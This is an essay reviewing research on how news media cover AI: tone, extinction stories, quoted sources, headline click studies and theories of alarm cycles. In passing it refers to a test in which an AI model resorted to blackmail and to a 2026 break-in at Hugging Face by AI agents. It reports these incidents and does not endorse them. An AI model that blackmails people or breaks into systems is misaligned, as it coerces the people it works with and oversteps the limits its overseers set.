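In newer studies a language model usually does the labelling and people check a sample of its work. Researchers often report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that belong) with recall (the share of items that belong and get flagged):

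F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a 2025 conference paper by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.82 at identifying articles that described an effect of AI and 0.90 at sorting harms into types. Those are good scores, but they only measure agreement with the researchers' own labels, so they could be high even if the researchers' definition of harm were odd.

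The hardest part of measuring tone is deciding what "negative" means. A 2023 headline in The Independent, *Elon Musk to launch 'TruthGPT' after warning of danger of 'annihilation'*, both announces a product and relays a warning. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, classified it under "impending danger" because of its dramatic language. A researcher studying how companies get publicity could reasonably classify it as a product launch. A researcher rating it as positive or negative about AI might hesitate, because the headline presents AI in general as the threat and Musk's AI as the alternative.

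Some negative headlines make AI seem less frightening. *Cleverest chatbot flunks French philosophy exam*, from The Times, makes the product look bad but also harmless. Roe and Perkins counted it under "negative capabilities", along with a chatbot's false claim that a mayor had been jailed for bribery. A Northern Echo headline about children using AI for homework ended "but don't worry", and they could not classify it.

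### Whether AI news is mostly negative

Fast and Horvitz found that The New York Times published two to three times as many optimistic articles about AI as pessimistic ones between 1986 and 2016. Both kinds multiplied after 2009. Some worries, such as loss of control and the effect on jobs, became more common, but optimistic articles still outnumbered pessimistic ones. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, overstates what Fast and Horvitz found when it describes their study as showing a change from largely optimistic coverage to more critical reporting.

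Optimism in their study included excitement about technical breakthroughs, so a newspaper could score high by covering them enthusiastically, without having weighed the evidence and found AI safe.

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) studied five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018, and attention to ethics rose sharply only towards the end of that period. According to Piper and Pearman, early studies of this kind found far more coverage of productivity and efficiency than of ethics or governance. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

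Most of that work concerns news from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Roe and Perkins collected 671 headlines about AI from British news outlets between January and May 2023. They labelled 37% "impending danger", 26% explanation, 13% positive capabilities and 11% negative capabilities, with the rest humorous, experimental or unclassified. The "impending danger" category is much wider than extinction, since it included a Daily Mail headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk. They give no figure for agreement between coders in describing their methods, which matters because the category depends on how dramatic a headline sounds.

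Newspaper headlines became more negative after ChatGPT's launch, according to Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024). They applied the same "AI anxiety index" to headlines from before and after the launch, which makes the comparison useful. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) report in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* that regional newspapers accounted for much of the rise in negativity.

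Piper and Pearman's sample runs from January 2022 to September 2024 and covers newspapers in North America, China, India and the Middle East. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each article by how it represented AI. In the four North American papers (The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Canada's Globe and Mail), 33% of AI articles were negative. The study's published coefficients imply that about 42% were neutral and 25% positive. In the other three regions, 13–15% were negative and more than half were positive.

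| News examined | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, 1986–2016 | Two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones | |
| 671 British headlines, January–May 2023 | 13% show AI as useful | 37% warn of danger; 11% show misuse or failure |
| 2,832 articles in four North American papers, 2022–2024 | About 25% | 33% |
| 6,092 articles in eight papers from China, India and the Middle East, 2022–2024 | 52–58% | 13–15% |

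Negative items make up less than half of each of these samples, though the British headlines come close at 48%. Still, AI news in Britain and North America has been more negative than positive since ChatGPT.

Piper and Pearman's figures are less exact than they look because the wording of the question and the choice of model both affected the labels. Their coefficients imply that the share of North American articles labeled negative could range from about 27% to about 41%, depending only on the model and which of eight prompts it received. This variation is too small to explain the gap between North America and the other regions, especially since they used the same models and prompts for every region.

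Piper and Pearman also asked whether North American newspapers are especially negative about AI or negative in general. They compared the AI articles with 1,000 others from each region. In North America, 41% of the other articles were negative, so AI coverage seems to have been slightly less negative than the rest of the news. This would count against the idea that editors treat AI as unusually threatening.

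The comparison has a weakness, though, because the other articles came from those the researchers had rejected as not really about AI. The published prompts ask how the story represents AI. That question doesn't suit a story about something else, so the answer may not show the newspaper's usual tone.

A second test has a similar difficulty. Piper and Pearman had the models state the moral of each story, and morals about caution were 15 percentage points more common in North America than elsewhere. After they adjusted for how negative the articles were, the gap shrank to 5 points. They took this as a sign that much of the caution comes from a general habit of negative reporting. But an article that warns about AI will often be labeled negative because of the warning, so adjusting for tone removes part of the concern about AI that the test was supposed to measure. Piper and Pearman acknowledged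 that their analysis can't establish causation.

The "caution" category is also broad. It includes morals about trust, responsibility, fairness and security, which can appear in a positive story about a well-run hospital system.

Positive coverage isn't necessarily better informed either. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a study of Chinese state-aligned media, whose coverage almost entirely left out risk and prominently featured national pride. If the dangers are real, coverage like that leaves readers too calm about them.

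### How much of the news concerns extinction

Allaham and colleagues come closest to measuring this. They gathered 31,252 online articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024, from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Using GPT-4o, they identified at least one reported harm in 12,385 articles (40%) and sorted the harms into seven types from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risks. One article could report several types.

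Among the American articles that reported harm:

- 37% covered social, economic or environmental harms, such as inequality.
- 31% covered deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns.
- 20% covered discrimination or toxic content.
- 20% covered AI systems that fail or are unsafe.
- 19.5% covered misinformation.

Privacy came lower, and harms from how people use AI, such as relying on it too much, came last in every country. In Britain, deliberate misuse narrowly came first, at 38%.

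There is no separate figure for extinction, which falls under unsafe and failing systems along with more ordinary problems, such as a chatbot with guardrails that break easily. Extinction therefore featured in roughly 20% at most of the American articles that reported harm. If 40% of American articles reported harm, as in the whole sample, that is at most about 8% of all American AI articles. The true share was probably well below that, although a few stories about people using AI to build biological weapons would fall under misuse instead.

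The New York Times figures also suggest that loss of control was a minor theme before 2016. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions in 30 years, even though they counted any paragraph that a single worker marked as expressing this fear. The share of AI articles expressing it had still more than tripled since the 1980s.

These numbers weigh against the claim that stories about extinction crowd out stories about present problems. Nielsen attributes a version of that claim to the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who calls the phenomenon an "AI panic". In the sample from Allaham and colleagues, immediate harms took up most of the reporting on risk. Weiss-Blatt could still be right about particular outlets, or about which stories are most prominent, since in these numbers a front-page story counts the same as a short item that few people read.

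Coverage also varied with an outlet's political leaning. When writing about unsafe systems, American outlets on the left tended to describe technical weakness, while those on the right tended to describe mass harm, loss of control or extinction. Outlets on the right covered discrimination by AI more than any other group of outlets (36% of their articles, against 25% on the left), but they often meant bias against conservatives. On the same topic, outlets on the left wrote about a pregnant woman wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition, and about unfair mortgage decisions for people of colour.

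Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, and paywalls blocked many of the rest, so their results mostly describe free news sites. The North American newspapers that Piper and Pearman studied are the kind of subscription titles this sample would tend to miss. Both sets of articles end in autumn 2024, before the blackmail test, the Hugging Face break-in and the calls for a slowdown, so neither can show how much space the news gave to extinction in 2026.

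### Who gets quoted

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of British AI coverage in the Telegraph, the Daily Mail and its website, the Guardian, HuffPost, the BBC and the British edition of Wired (outlets listed in Brennen, *Making Robots Public*, 2019). Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to a company's product, announcement or initiative. Companies supplied 33% of the unique sources and universities 17%. Elon Musk was mentioned in 12% of articles (Oxford Martin School, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*, 2018).

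Company sources were thus the largest group, but not a majority. Brennen and Nielsen mainly criticized newspapers for often repeating companies' self-interested claims about AI's value and presenting AI as a solution to public problems, with little mention of the debate over its effects.

Academics who appear in AI news are not always independent of industry. The Reuters Institute's 2019 follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, counted mentions of the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States across 114 news outlets. The 16% with ties to industry received 65% of the mentions but only 18% of the academic citations. In each country, ten people received at least 70% of the mentions, while more than half of the specialists received none.

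The Reuters Institute estimated that a scholar's tie to industry was associated with about 35 times as many mentions in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States, though it warned that these estimates were highly uncertain. A scholar's citation count didn't predict mentions. Journalists told the researchers that they return to people who give quick, usable quotes, and some admitted reusing quotes from press releases or other newspapers. Technology companies also have large press offices. But press attention may also lead to industry ties, since companies recruit academics who are already famous.

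Mentions are a loose measure of whose views the coverage conveys. A reporter may mention a scholar to criticise the scholar's employer, and a former employee may be the employer's harshest critic. A simple label such as "industry tie" doesn't distinguish a former employee's warning from a sales pitch.

These counts also predate ChatGPT. Since its release, AI has become a subject for political and crime reporters as well as technology reporters, which may have brought in more officials, campaigners and victims as sources. The 2018 figures show that company sources had a large advantage then, but they are weak evidence about which sources appear in the coverage now.

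### Promotional or alarmist

Nielsen argues that AI coverage is mostly led by industry and often accepts companies' claims without checking them, and cites the 2018 British study's figures on company sources and product stories. Roe and Perkins argue that coverage tends towards sensational warnings, and cite the same study's criticism of sensational coverage of threats to the world.

Part of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different periods. Much of the research behind Nielsen's view covers the years before ChatGPT, while Roe and Perkins studied the months just after its release. Sanguinetti and Palomo's index suggests that the tone did darken between those periods. Nielsen acknowledges that the early research on ChatGPT headlines may be closer to Weiss-Blatt's description.

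Outlets explain at least as much of the difference in tone. In the same years, and measured by the same method, North American papers were more than twice as likely as papers elsewhere to be negative about AI. Tone also varies by subject within a newspaper. In Piper and Pearman's North American articles, those about politics, the media and law leaned negative, while those about healthcare, computer chips, retail and finance were more positive. People who mainly read the business section may therefore see more favorable coverage of AI than people who mainly read the politics pages.

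The same headlines could support a conclusion of panic or of hype, depending only on how researchers code them. Roe and Perkins treated "explanation" headlines as neutral, but many of these announced a new feature from Microsoft, Snapchat or OpenAI. Someone who regards such announcements as free advertising could code them as positive. If every explanation counted as positive, positive headlines would make up 39% of the 671 in the sample, and headlines about danger 37%. That would overcount the positive headlines, because some explanations only told readers what a chatbot is.

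The two descriptions also conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Brennen and Nielsen counted who spoke and what prompted the story, while Roe and Perkins judged the headline's tone. A story can be both led by industry and alarmist. Roe and Perkins's examples of impending danger include two such headlines, one about Musk's product launch and one in the Telegraph in which OpenAI's chief executive told US senators that AI could do "significant harm".

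This combination could mean that coverage oversells the companies' products or that it passes on warnings people have reason to heed. Separate totals for tone and sources can't distinguish the two. Researchers would have to record the speaker, the claim and any independent check for each article, and then see whether newspapers question a company's warnings more or less than its promises.

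## Behavioural studies: whether bad news draws more clicks, shares and attention

One possible reason for the negative tone of recent AI news in Britain and North America is that bad news attracts more readers. Asking people what they like to read is a poor way to test this. Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, cite earlier research in which people who said they wanted more positive news still chose negative stories. Behavioural studies instead record what people click on and share, and how their bodies react.

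### Clicks at Upworthy

The best-known evidence comes from Upworthy, an American website that at its peak reached more people than The New York Times. Its editors usually wrote about 25 headlines for each story and compared a few of them in A/B tests, in which the site showed each visitor one version at random and counted the clicks. The click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the site showed the headline.

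Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, obtained 22,743 of these tests, run between January 2013 and April 2015. They removed tests that had varied only the picture, or something else besides the headline, which left 12,448 tests of 53,699 headlines, shown 205 million times and clicked 2.8 million times. The journal had approved the hypotheses and methods before the researchers saw these data, so they couldn't adjust their predictions to fit the results.

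They counted how many words in each headline appeared on a list of 744 negative words (such as "wrong", "bad" and "awful") or 620 positive ones (such as "love" and "beautiful"). Then they fitted this model, in simplified form:

log-odds of a click = appeal of the story + a × share of positive words + b × share of negative words + adjustments for length, complexity and date

The model includes a term for the story's appeal because some stories attract more clicks under any headline. Without it, a popular story with a gloomy headline would make it look as though the gloom had attracted the clicks.

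In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click-through rate was 1.39%, so one negative word would raise it to 1.42%, adding about 32 clicks per 100,000 showings. A press release about the study, *Headlines with a negative twist boost the consumption of online news* (2023), gave the increase as "from around 1.4% to 2.3%", which would mean about 900 extra clicks instead of 32.

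Other qualities of a headline can matter far more. In one test, two headlines for the same story each had one word from the researchers' list of negative words. The one ending "It Still Crushed Me" had a click-through rate of 1.10%, and the one containing "Something Incredibly Troubling" had a rate of 0.66%.

Upworthy assigned visitors to headlines at random, but its editors chose the words, so a headline with a negative word may also be more vivid or more specific. The model adjusts for only a few such differences. Counting words is also a crude way to measure tone. The word list classed "kind" as positive even in the phrase "kind of important", and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with people's ratings of the headlines (1 would be perfect agreement).

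Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced the original results from the same data. The original researchers wrote in *Response to Replication Report of "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"* that their main claim also held up when tested with other methods.

The low click-through rate may matter more for public belief than the effect of any single word. Out of 100,000 showings, about 98,600 led to no click. If AI news has a similar click-through rate, most people who saw a headline that an AI model "turns to blackmail" never read that the company and the engineer were fictional.

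### Fear words and headlines about extinction

Robertson and colleagues also used a second word list to look at particular emotions. They had predicted that words expressing anger, fear and sadness would all raise clicks, but only words expressing sadness did.

| Type of word | Change in the odds of a click for a typical increase (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Sadness | +0.7% |
| Anger | No clear effect |
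| Fear | −0.7% |
| Joy | −0.9% |

Among headlines with emotional words, those in which fear made up more of the emotional mix got slightly fewer clicks. At the average click-through rate, the difference is about 10 clicks in 100,000 showings. The researchers scored each headline by its mix of emotions, so one whose only emotional word was a fearful one would score 100% for fear. They left out headlines with no emotional words, so the result doesn't compare frightening headlines with neutral ones.

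A headline about extinction would probably count as both negative and fearful, and the results for negativity and fear point in opposite directions. The two results can't simply be added together, because they come from separate models that score words differently. Still, they are a reason to doubt that stories about extinction are the AI stories people most want to open. A sad story about an illustrator who lost her work to an image generator might get more clicks.

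Earlier research had linked anger and fear to the spread of posts online. Robertson and colleagues suggested that their results differed because people click privately on what interests them but share publicly, partly to show others what they care about or which group they belong to. The findings on moral language fit this explanation, since earlier studies had found that it helps posts spread, but at Upworthy it reduced clicks. Someone might share a warning about extinction to alert friends without wanting to read the article. The researchers offered this explanation after seeing their results, and it can't be tested with the Upworthy data, which don't include shares.

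None of these studies reports clicks or shares for AI headlines separately. Robertson and colleagues sorted Upworthy's stories by topic but had no category for AI, and the tests ended more than seven years before ChatGPT appeared. Negative words had the strongest effect in stories about government and the economy, a category that might include some AI news today. A newsroom could test AI headlines by running the blackmail story under two headlines, only one of which mentioned that the scenario was fictional.

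### Whether the effect holds on other websites

Upworthy pioneered clickbait, and its readers seem to have tired of clickbait, since the site's click-through rates fell steeply over time. Results from one unusual website may not apply to newspapers.

*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, a much broader study released as a preprint (before peer review), found that negative wording had no average effect across more than 150,000 randomised headline tests on 398 news platforms. Negative wording helped on some platforms and hurt on others, and neither the content nor the structure of the platforms explained the difference. Words about fear or threats had no clear average effect either.

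To find out why platforms differed, the researchers ran five experiments with 8,369 people. In some of them, participants imagined looking for either trustworthy or entertaining news, then rated how likely they were to read articles with various headlines. People looking for trustworthy news tended to see negative wording as an attempt to manipulate them, which put them off. According to *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, this happened even with important topics (vaccine safety and mental health in one experiment). For people who wanted entertainment, the same wording could make a headline more appealing.

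This explanation would reconcile the two sets of headline tests if Upworthy's readers mostly wanted to be entertained, but nobody has checked this. The experiments also measured what people said they would read, which may differ from what they would click on. But if the explanation is right, a serious newspaper could lose some readers by running a headline about the end of humanity. The Politico poll found that many people already suspect the warnings themselves are a sales pitch.

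### Sharing on social media

Watson and colleagues studied 95,282 articles published between 2019 and 2021 by the Daily Mail, the Guardian, The New York Times and the New York Post. They counted the 579 million Facebook and Twitter posts that linked to these articles. They used software to score the emotional words in each article and classed the article as negative if the average score was below zero.

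Negative articles got 91% more shares than positive ones, after adjusting for differences such as length and date. The effect was larger on Facebook (98%) than on Twitter (34%), and on Facebook it was larger for the two right-leaning papers (122%) than for the two left-leaning ones (70%). Negative articles about a newspaper's political opponents were shared even more. The results for sport were mixed.

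The 91% is not directly comparable with Upworthy's 2.3%, because the first figure is for the tone of a whole article and the second is for a single word. Upworthy also tested several headlines for the same story, whereas Watson and colleagues compared different stories. An article about a deadly earthquake is more negative than one about a flower show, but people may share it because the news is more important. The effect persisted when the researchers adjusted for topic, but topic is only a rough guide to importance.

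*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) found almost the opposite in 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news outlets in the United States and five European countries. Negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions (such as likes) and 13% fewer comments than other posts, with no significant difference in shares.

The studies conflict partly because they counted different things. Watson and colleagues included links that anyone posted, while Talaga and colleagues counted only responses to the outlets' own posts. If a reader shared a link from a newspaper's website with friends on Facebook, that share would be counted in the first study but not the second.

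Results also depend on which outlets a study covers. Talaga and colleagues found that negativity was associated with more engagement at some outlets and less at others, so a study of one or a few could find either result. In their raw data on non-political subjects, the median negative post got 107 reactions and the median of the other posts got 59, but that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for outlet and date.

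*How-to Present News on Social Media* (2020) compared news headlines with the tweets that outlets wrote to promote them, and found that the most effective way to rewrite a headline varied by outlet. At Fox News, clickbait wording brought more likes and retweets but fewer replies.

### Bodily reactions and differences between people

Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019), in *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, tested whether people in 17 countries on six continents react more strongly to bad news. They showed participants real video news stories while measuring skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, and variation in heart rate, both common measures of arousal and attention.

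The Institute for Social Research's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* reports that both were higher, on average, during negative stories than during positive ones. But the difference was not statistically significant in every country, and individuals varied greatly. Soroka and colleagues concluded that there may be a large audience for positive news, and that journalists might reconsider the saying "if it bleeds, it leads".

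That conclusion goes a little beyond the measurements. The participants watched stories the researchers chose, and a person can react strongly to a video without wanting to see another like it. PsyPost's *Negative news evokes stronger psychophysiological reactions than positive news* (2020) similarly says the variation suggests that many people might prefer positive or neutral news.

This variation suggests caution in interpreting averages from other studies. Upworthy's 2.3% could mean that negativity slightly attracted nearly everyone, or that it strongly attracted a few people and put others off, which partly offset the effect. The archive records only totals for each headline, so researchers can't tell which happened. Watson and colleagues also had no information about the individuals who shared the articles.

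*The Paradox of Negative News*, a preprint, argues that people pay more attention to bad news at first but begin to avoid it as they see more of it. If so, the tenth warning about AI would draw fewer readers than the first, even if it were better supported.

### From clicks to editors' choices

A tiny effect could still change the news if editors or software selected for it thousands of times. *LOLA* (2024), a paper on automated headline testing, reports that the average version in Upworthy's tests was shown 3,569 times and got about 54 clicks. With that many showings, a negative word adds about one click, while chance alone typically moves the count by about seven.

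Suppose two headlines are equally appealing except that one has an extra negative word. In a test of average size, the more negative headline would get more clicks about 55% of the time. An editor would have to show each version about two million times to detect the difference reliably. But a newsroom that always published the winner would favour negative headlines even if nobody there had detected the difference. After 1,000 such tests, it would have published about 550 of the more negative headlines instead of the 500 expected by chance. In practice the excess would be smaller, because real headlines differ in many ways that matter more than one word.

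Ranking algorithms, the software that decides which posts people see, could enlarge the effect further. If a platform showed a story to new groups of people in ten rounds, with each group's size depending on clicks in the previous round, an advantage of 2.3% in every round would multiply to about 26%. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) models this kind of process. It uses headline tests to estimate how much various features of a message affect clicks, then simulates how messages spread with and without A/B testing. The simulation assumes a simple rule for how people decide to click, so it can show only how such a process might work.

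There is some direct evidence that sharing builds on itself. Watson and colleagues found that negative articles got 34% more tweets than positive ones, or 61% more including retweets. They could only speculate that Facebook's algorithm favours negative articles. Talaga and colleagues doubted that platforms prioritise negative news, since extra visibility should have brought those posts at least as many reactions as other posts.

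The effect on journalists is also an assumption. Watson and colleagues proposed that reporters notice how widely their negative articles spread and then write more of them, but they didn't measure this. Nieman Lab, a site about the news business, summarised the Upworthy study by telling readers to add a negative word to a headline and "get 2.3% more clicks, on average", but it is unknown whether anyone followed this advice.

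In *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Lönnqvist (2026) similarly argues that journals and the media favour dramatic, pessimistic social psychology findings about human nature, even if nobody intends to spread pessimism. In three introductory textbooks, he found that subjects such as prejudice and aggression took up about four times as many pages as helping and cooperation. His theory predicts this imbalance, but a page count can't show that competition for attention caused it.

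Negative news has not crowded out the rest, as it should have if clicks strongly governed what newsrooms publish. Even at Upworthy, which tested headlines constantly, positive words were slightly more common than negative ones. Between 29% and 42% of the articles at the four newspapers were negative, and in the study by Talaga and colleagues, only about 13% of a typical outlet's Facebook posts were negative.

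Clicks explain promotional coverage of AI even less well. Positive words reduced clicks at Upworthy, so an editor who followed those results would avoid cheerful headlines about new products. Yet company news prompted most of the British AI articles that Brennen and Nielsen examined. The companies' large press offices are a more likely reason than readers' tastes.

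## Attention over time: waves of alarm about technology and AI

News stories about a danger tend to surge and then taper off over months or years, a pattern this section calls an alarm cycle. Earlier generations worried about radio and comic books, and the worry passed. Some people conclude that alarm about AI will also pass and should be taken no more seriously than those earlier worries. Three theories of such cycles help test that conclusion, although none was originally about AI.

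### Downs: alarm, then boredom

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, asked why American concern about the environment had changed so much faster than the environment. He thought that most domestic problems pass through five stages:

1. The public hasn't noticed the problem, though some experts or interest groups may already be alarmed. Conditions are usually worse now than they will be when the public takes an interest.
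2. A dramatic event alarms people, who are also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise that a solution would cost a great deal and require sacrifices from those who benefit from the present arrangements.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored. By then another problem is usually entering its second stage.
5. The problem drops into the background, with occasional revivals. It still gets more attention on average than it did before its discovery, and the institutions created to deal with it usually survive.

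Downs expected attention to decline for problems that hurt a minority, arise from something that benefits a majority or a powerful few, and aren't exciting in themselves. AI easily meets the second condition. It fits the first less well, because extinction would affect everyone, and it hasn't happened. AI also fits the third less well, because it is more exciting than traffic congestion, at least while new incidents keep occurring, and that should delay the decline.

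The theory is hard to refute because a stage can be any length and interest can revive at any point in the final stage. A new burst of AI stories could therefore be the start of a cycle or part of the final stage of an old one.

### Vasterman: news that produces more news

Downs's explanation relies mostly on the public's boredom. The Dutch media researcher Vasterman (1995) looked at newsrooms instead. He pointed out that a sudden increase in news about a problem, such as flesh-eating viruses, may suggest that the problem is getting worse, when in many cases the increase has another cause.

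By 2005 he had a full account of the process, in which one event triggers a wave of news. Reporters then look for similar events, follow one another's stories, and cover reactions that the coverage provoked. Those reactions include new statements, which are also news, so the wave can grow even if the problem doesn't change any further.

The German researchers Kepplinger and Habermeier had already tested part of this in 1995. They chose events that news coverage can't cause, such as earthquakes, so they could compare the number of reports with the number of events. After one very prominent case, the media reported similar events much more than before.

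Vasterman called these waves "media hypes" but later saw two problems with the idea. The word implies exaggeration, which nobody can demonstrate without an independent count of the events. Researchers also often cannot separate events that would have happened anyway from those the coverage caused.

News waves can depart far from the events that trigger them. According to Pereira Rosa (2018, *How a small-scale panic turns into an unstoppable news wave*), Portugal's national media distorted a 2005 incident on a beach into a mass mugging, a type of crime known from Brazil, and counterarguments had little effect once the wave was under way. Such waves may not be getting more common. Van Atteveldt and colleagues searched about four million articles from 1950 to 2014 in the Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf and found no increase.

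### Orben: the same worry about each new technology

Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, began with a paediatrician, Mary Preston, who studied hundreds of American children in 1941. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Orben, a psychologist, noticed that later researchers asked nearly identical questions about comic books, television, video games and social media. She described a cycle with four stages:

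1. Panic creation: people assume that technology is the main cause of social change, and blame a new device for a trend that already worries them. Editors, politicians and other respected figures then describe it as a threat.
2. Political outsourcing: politicians win approval by standing up to technology companies, but leave scientists to find the answers.
3. Wheel reinvention: with no theory to carry over from earlier technologies, scientists start again with the crudest question, whether the device harms everyone who uses it.
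4. No progress, new panic: useful results come too late to guide policy, and a newer technology takes over the public's attention.

The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham's campaign against comic books in the 1950s followed this pattern. It helped bring in restrictive laws, but teenage aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed it on video games and song lyrics.

Orben's main complaint about this cycle was that science moved too slowly, not that the fears were foolish. In her examples, the worry faded when society moved on, without evidence ever resolving it, so the end of a panic didn't show that the technology was safe. More recently, she and her colleague J. Nathan Matias argued that research can't keep up with digital technology and that scientists and policymakers should fix this before AI exposes people to further risks, according to the University of Cambridge.

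### What the theories predict about AI

| Theory | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Downs | Interest in AI catastrophe falls as people learn what preventing it would cost, even if the danger is unchanged | Interest stays high for years, or rises and falls with measured harm |
| Vasterman | A striking incident leads to many stories about lesser incidents and about people's reactions | Stories increase only as fast as independently recorded incidents |
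| Orben | Research starts afresh, results come late, and worry moves to a newer technology with the question still open | Research settles the question, or guides policy in time |

Orben's theory is the hardest to apply to extinction. Her examples are mostly about children's leisure, and the critics tended to think they themselves were immune to the harm. Many of the people who warn about AI build it and count themselves among the possible victims.

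The hype cycle, a chart from the consultancy Gartner, is better known than any of these theories but less useful here. It shows expectations of a new technology rising sharply, collapsing and then recovering to a plateau of productive use. The chart has no unit for expectations, so if two people place AI at different points on it, no measurement can settle which of them is right. It also covers only whether a technology will prove useful, so it can't represent one that works well and does harm.

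### Early waves: 1958 and 2014–15

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that sorted images using 400 light sensors. The New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, and the journal Science printed "Human Brains Replaced?" Some of the bold language came from Rosenblatt (1958), who introduced the perceptron in his laboratory's magazine as "a machine which senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind".

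Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* describes the mood of the decade as "hysteria", but this is an impression. A few headlines can't show how much coverage there was or how many people worried, and these suggest wonder at least as much as fear.

Work on neural networks, machines like the perceptron, later lost favour. The official story was that researchers had shown the approach to be a dead end. The sociologist Olazaran argued that this story owed much to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach with its own funding and authority. Public boredom may have had little to do with this loss of favour. Neural networks revived in the late 1980s and are the basis of today's AI models, so the earlier loss of interest was a poor guide to what the technology could do.

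The next famous warnings came from celebrities. In October 2014 Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and that December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Fast and Horvitz's data on New York Times coverage, which include this period, show that a growing share of AI articles mentioned fear of losing control of AI. But there were fewer than eight such mentions a year on average, so a few reports of Musk's and Hawking's remarks could noticeably raise the figure for a single year.

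Optimistic and pessimistic coverage had both begun to rise five years before the two men joined in, which suggests that progress in the technology was prompting articles of every kind.

### Whether interest lasted after May 2023

Two open letters drew much of the attention to AI risk in the spring of 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. A one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI followed in May.

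Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, used Google Trends to track worldwide searches for "AI extinction" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches peaked briefly in late May 2023, when the statement appeared. The British government's international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on searches.

But interest stayed above its old level. Trippenbach and colleagues describe uneven growth over the whole period, from a very low base. That fits Downs's last stage, in which a problem keeps more attention than it had before its discovery. The AI Safety Institute, which Britain set up at the time of the summit, also fits this stage because it outlasted the burst of searches.

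A smaller peak, unrelated to extinction, came in August 2025, when searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot. Those searches had also peaked in April 2023 and October 2024, during coverage of two other deaths. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the coverage of Raine's death, then rose.

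These results suggest that a particular death attracts more curiosity than a general warning, but search data have limits. Google Trends reports a term's share of all searches, not the number of searches, and rescales the chart so that the highest point is 100. When several terms appear on one chart, the term with the highest peak sets the scale. If the peak for "AI suicide" were 50 times the peak for "AI extinction", the line for "AI extinction" would never rise above 2 and would look flat even if its share of searches had doubled.

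The choice of search phrase also matters. Someone frightened by the statement might have searched for "Geoffrey Hinton" or "is ChatGPT dangerous" instead, or not searched at all because they had already learned its contents from the article. People can also worry without searching. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves report polls in which concern about losing control of AI held steady at around 60%.

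They are also campaigners who want the AI safety movement to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, and weak interest in extinction helps their argument. They acknowledge that search patterns are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting political action.

### The wave of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the kind of trigger Vasterman had in mind. It was sudden and easy to describe, and newsrooms soon had a film to compare it with. By September, some of the news was about reactions to earlier news. For example, at least four outlets ran stories based on the Politico poll. In Vasterman's terms, these stories reported a response that earlier coverage had helped to produce.

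But new information and events also helped sustain the wave. The investigators' August report contained facts that nobody outside the companies had known in July, and it changed the accepted explanation of the agents' motive. Later OpenAI stopped some of its training and shelved a model. Those decisions were costly and would have been news even in a quiet month.

It is too early to say whether attention will decline as Downs described. Trippenbach and colleagues' search data end ten months before the break-in. Tracking the same searches through 2027 would show whether the incident holds attention longer than the 2023 statement did.

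### Paid videos

Advocates paid for some of the attention in 2026. ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A video that it paid another creator to make in 2025 drew 1.6 million views, and it sponsored an episode of the science show SciShow that drew 1.8 million.

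The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects since 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks and required that 60% of their work in that time be about AI's effects on society.

The paid video had 200 times the audience of ControlAI's whole channel, but that mostly reflects the creator's existing audience. Many of those viewers would have watched whatever the creator posted that week. It would be better to compare the video with the same creator's unsponsored ones. If the one about AI did no better than usual, the payment bought viewers, but their number isn't evidence that the subject interests people.

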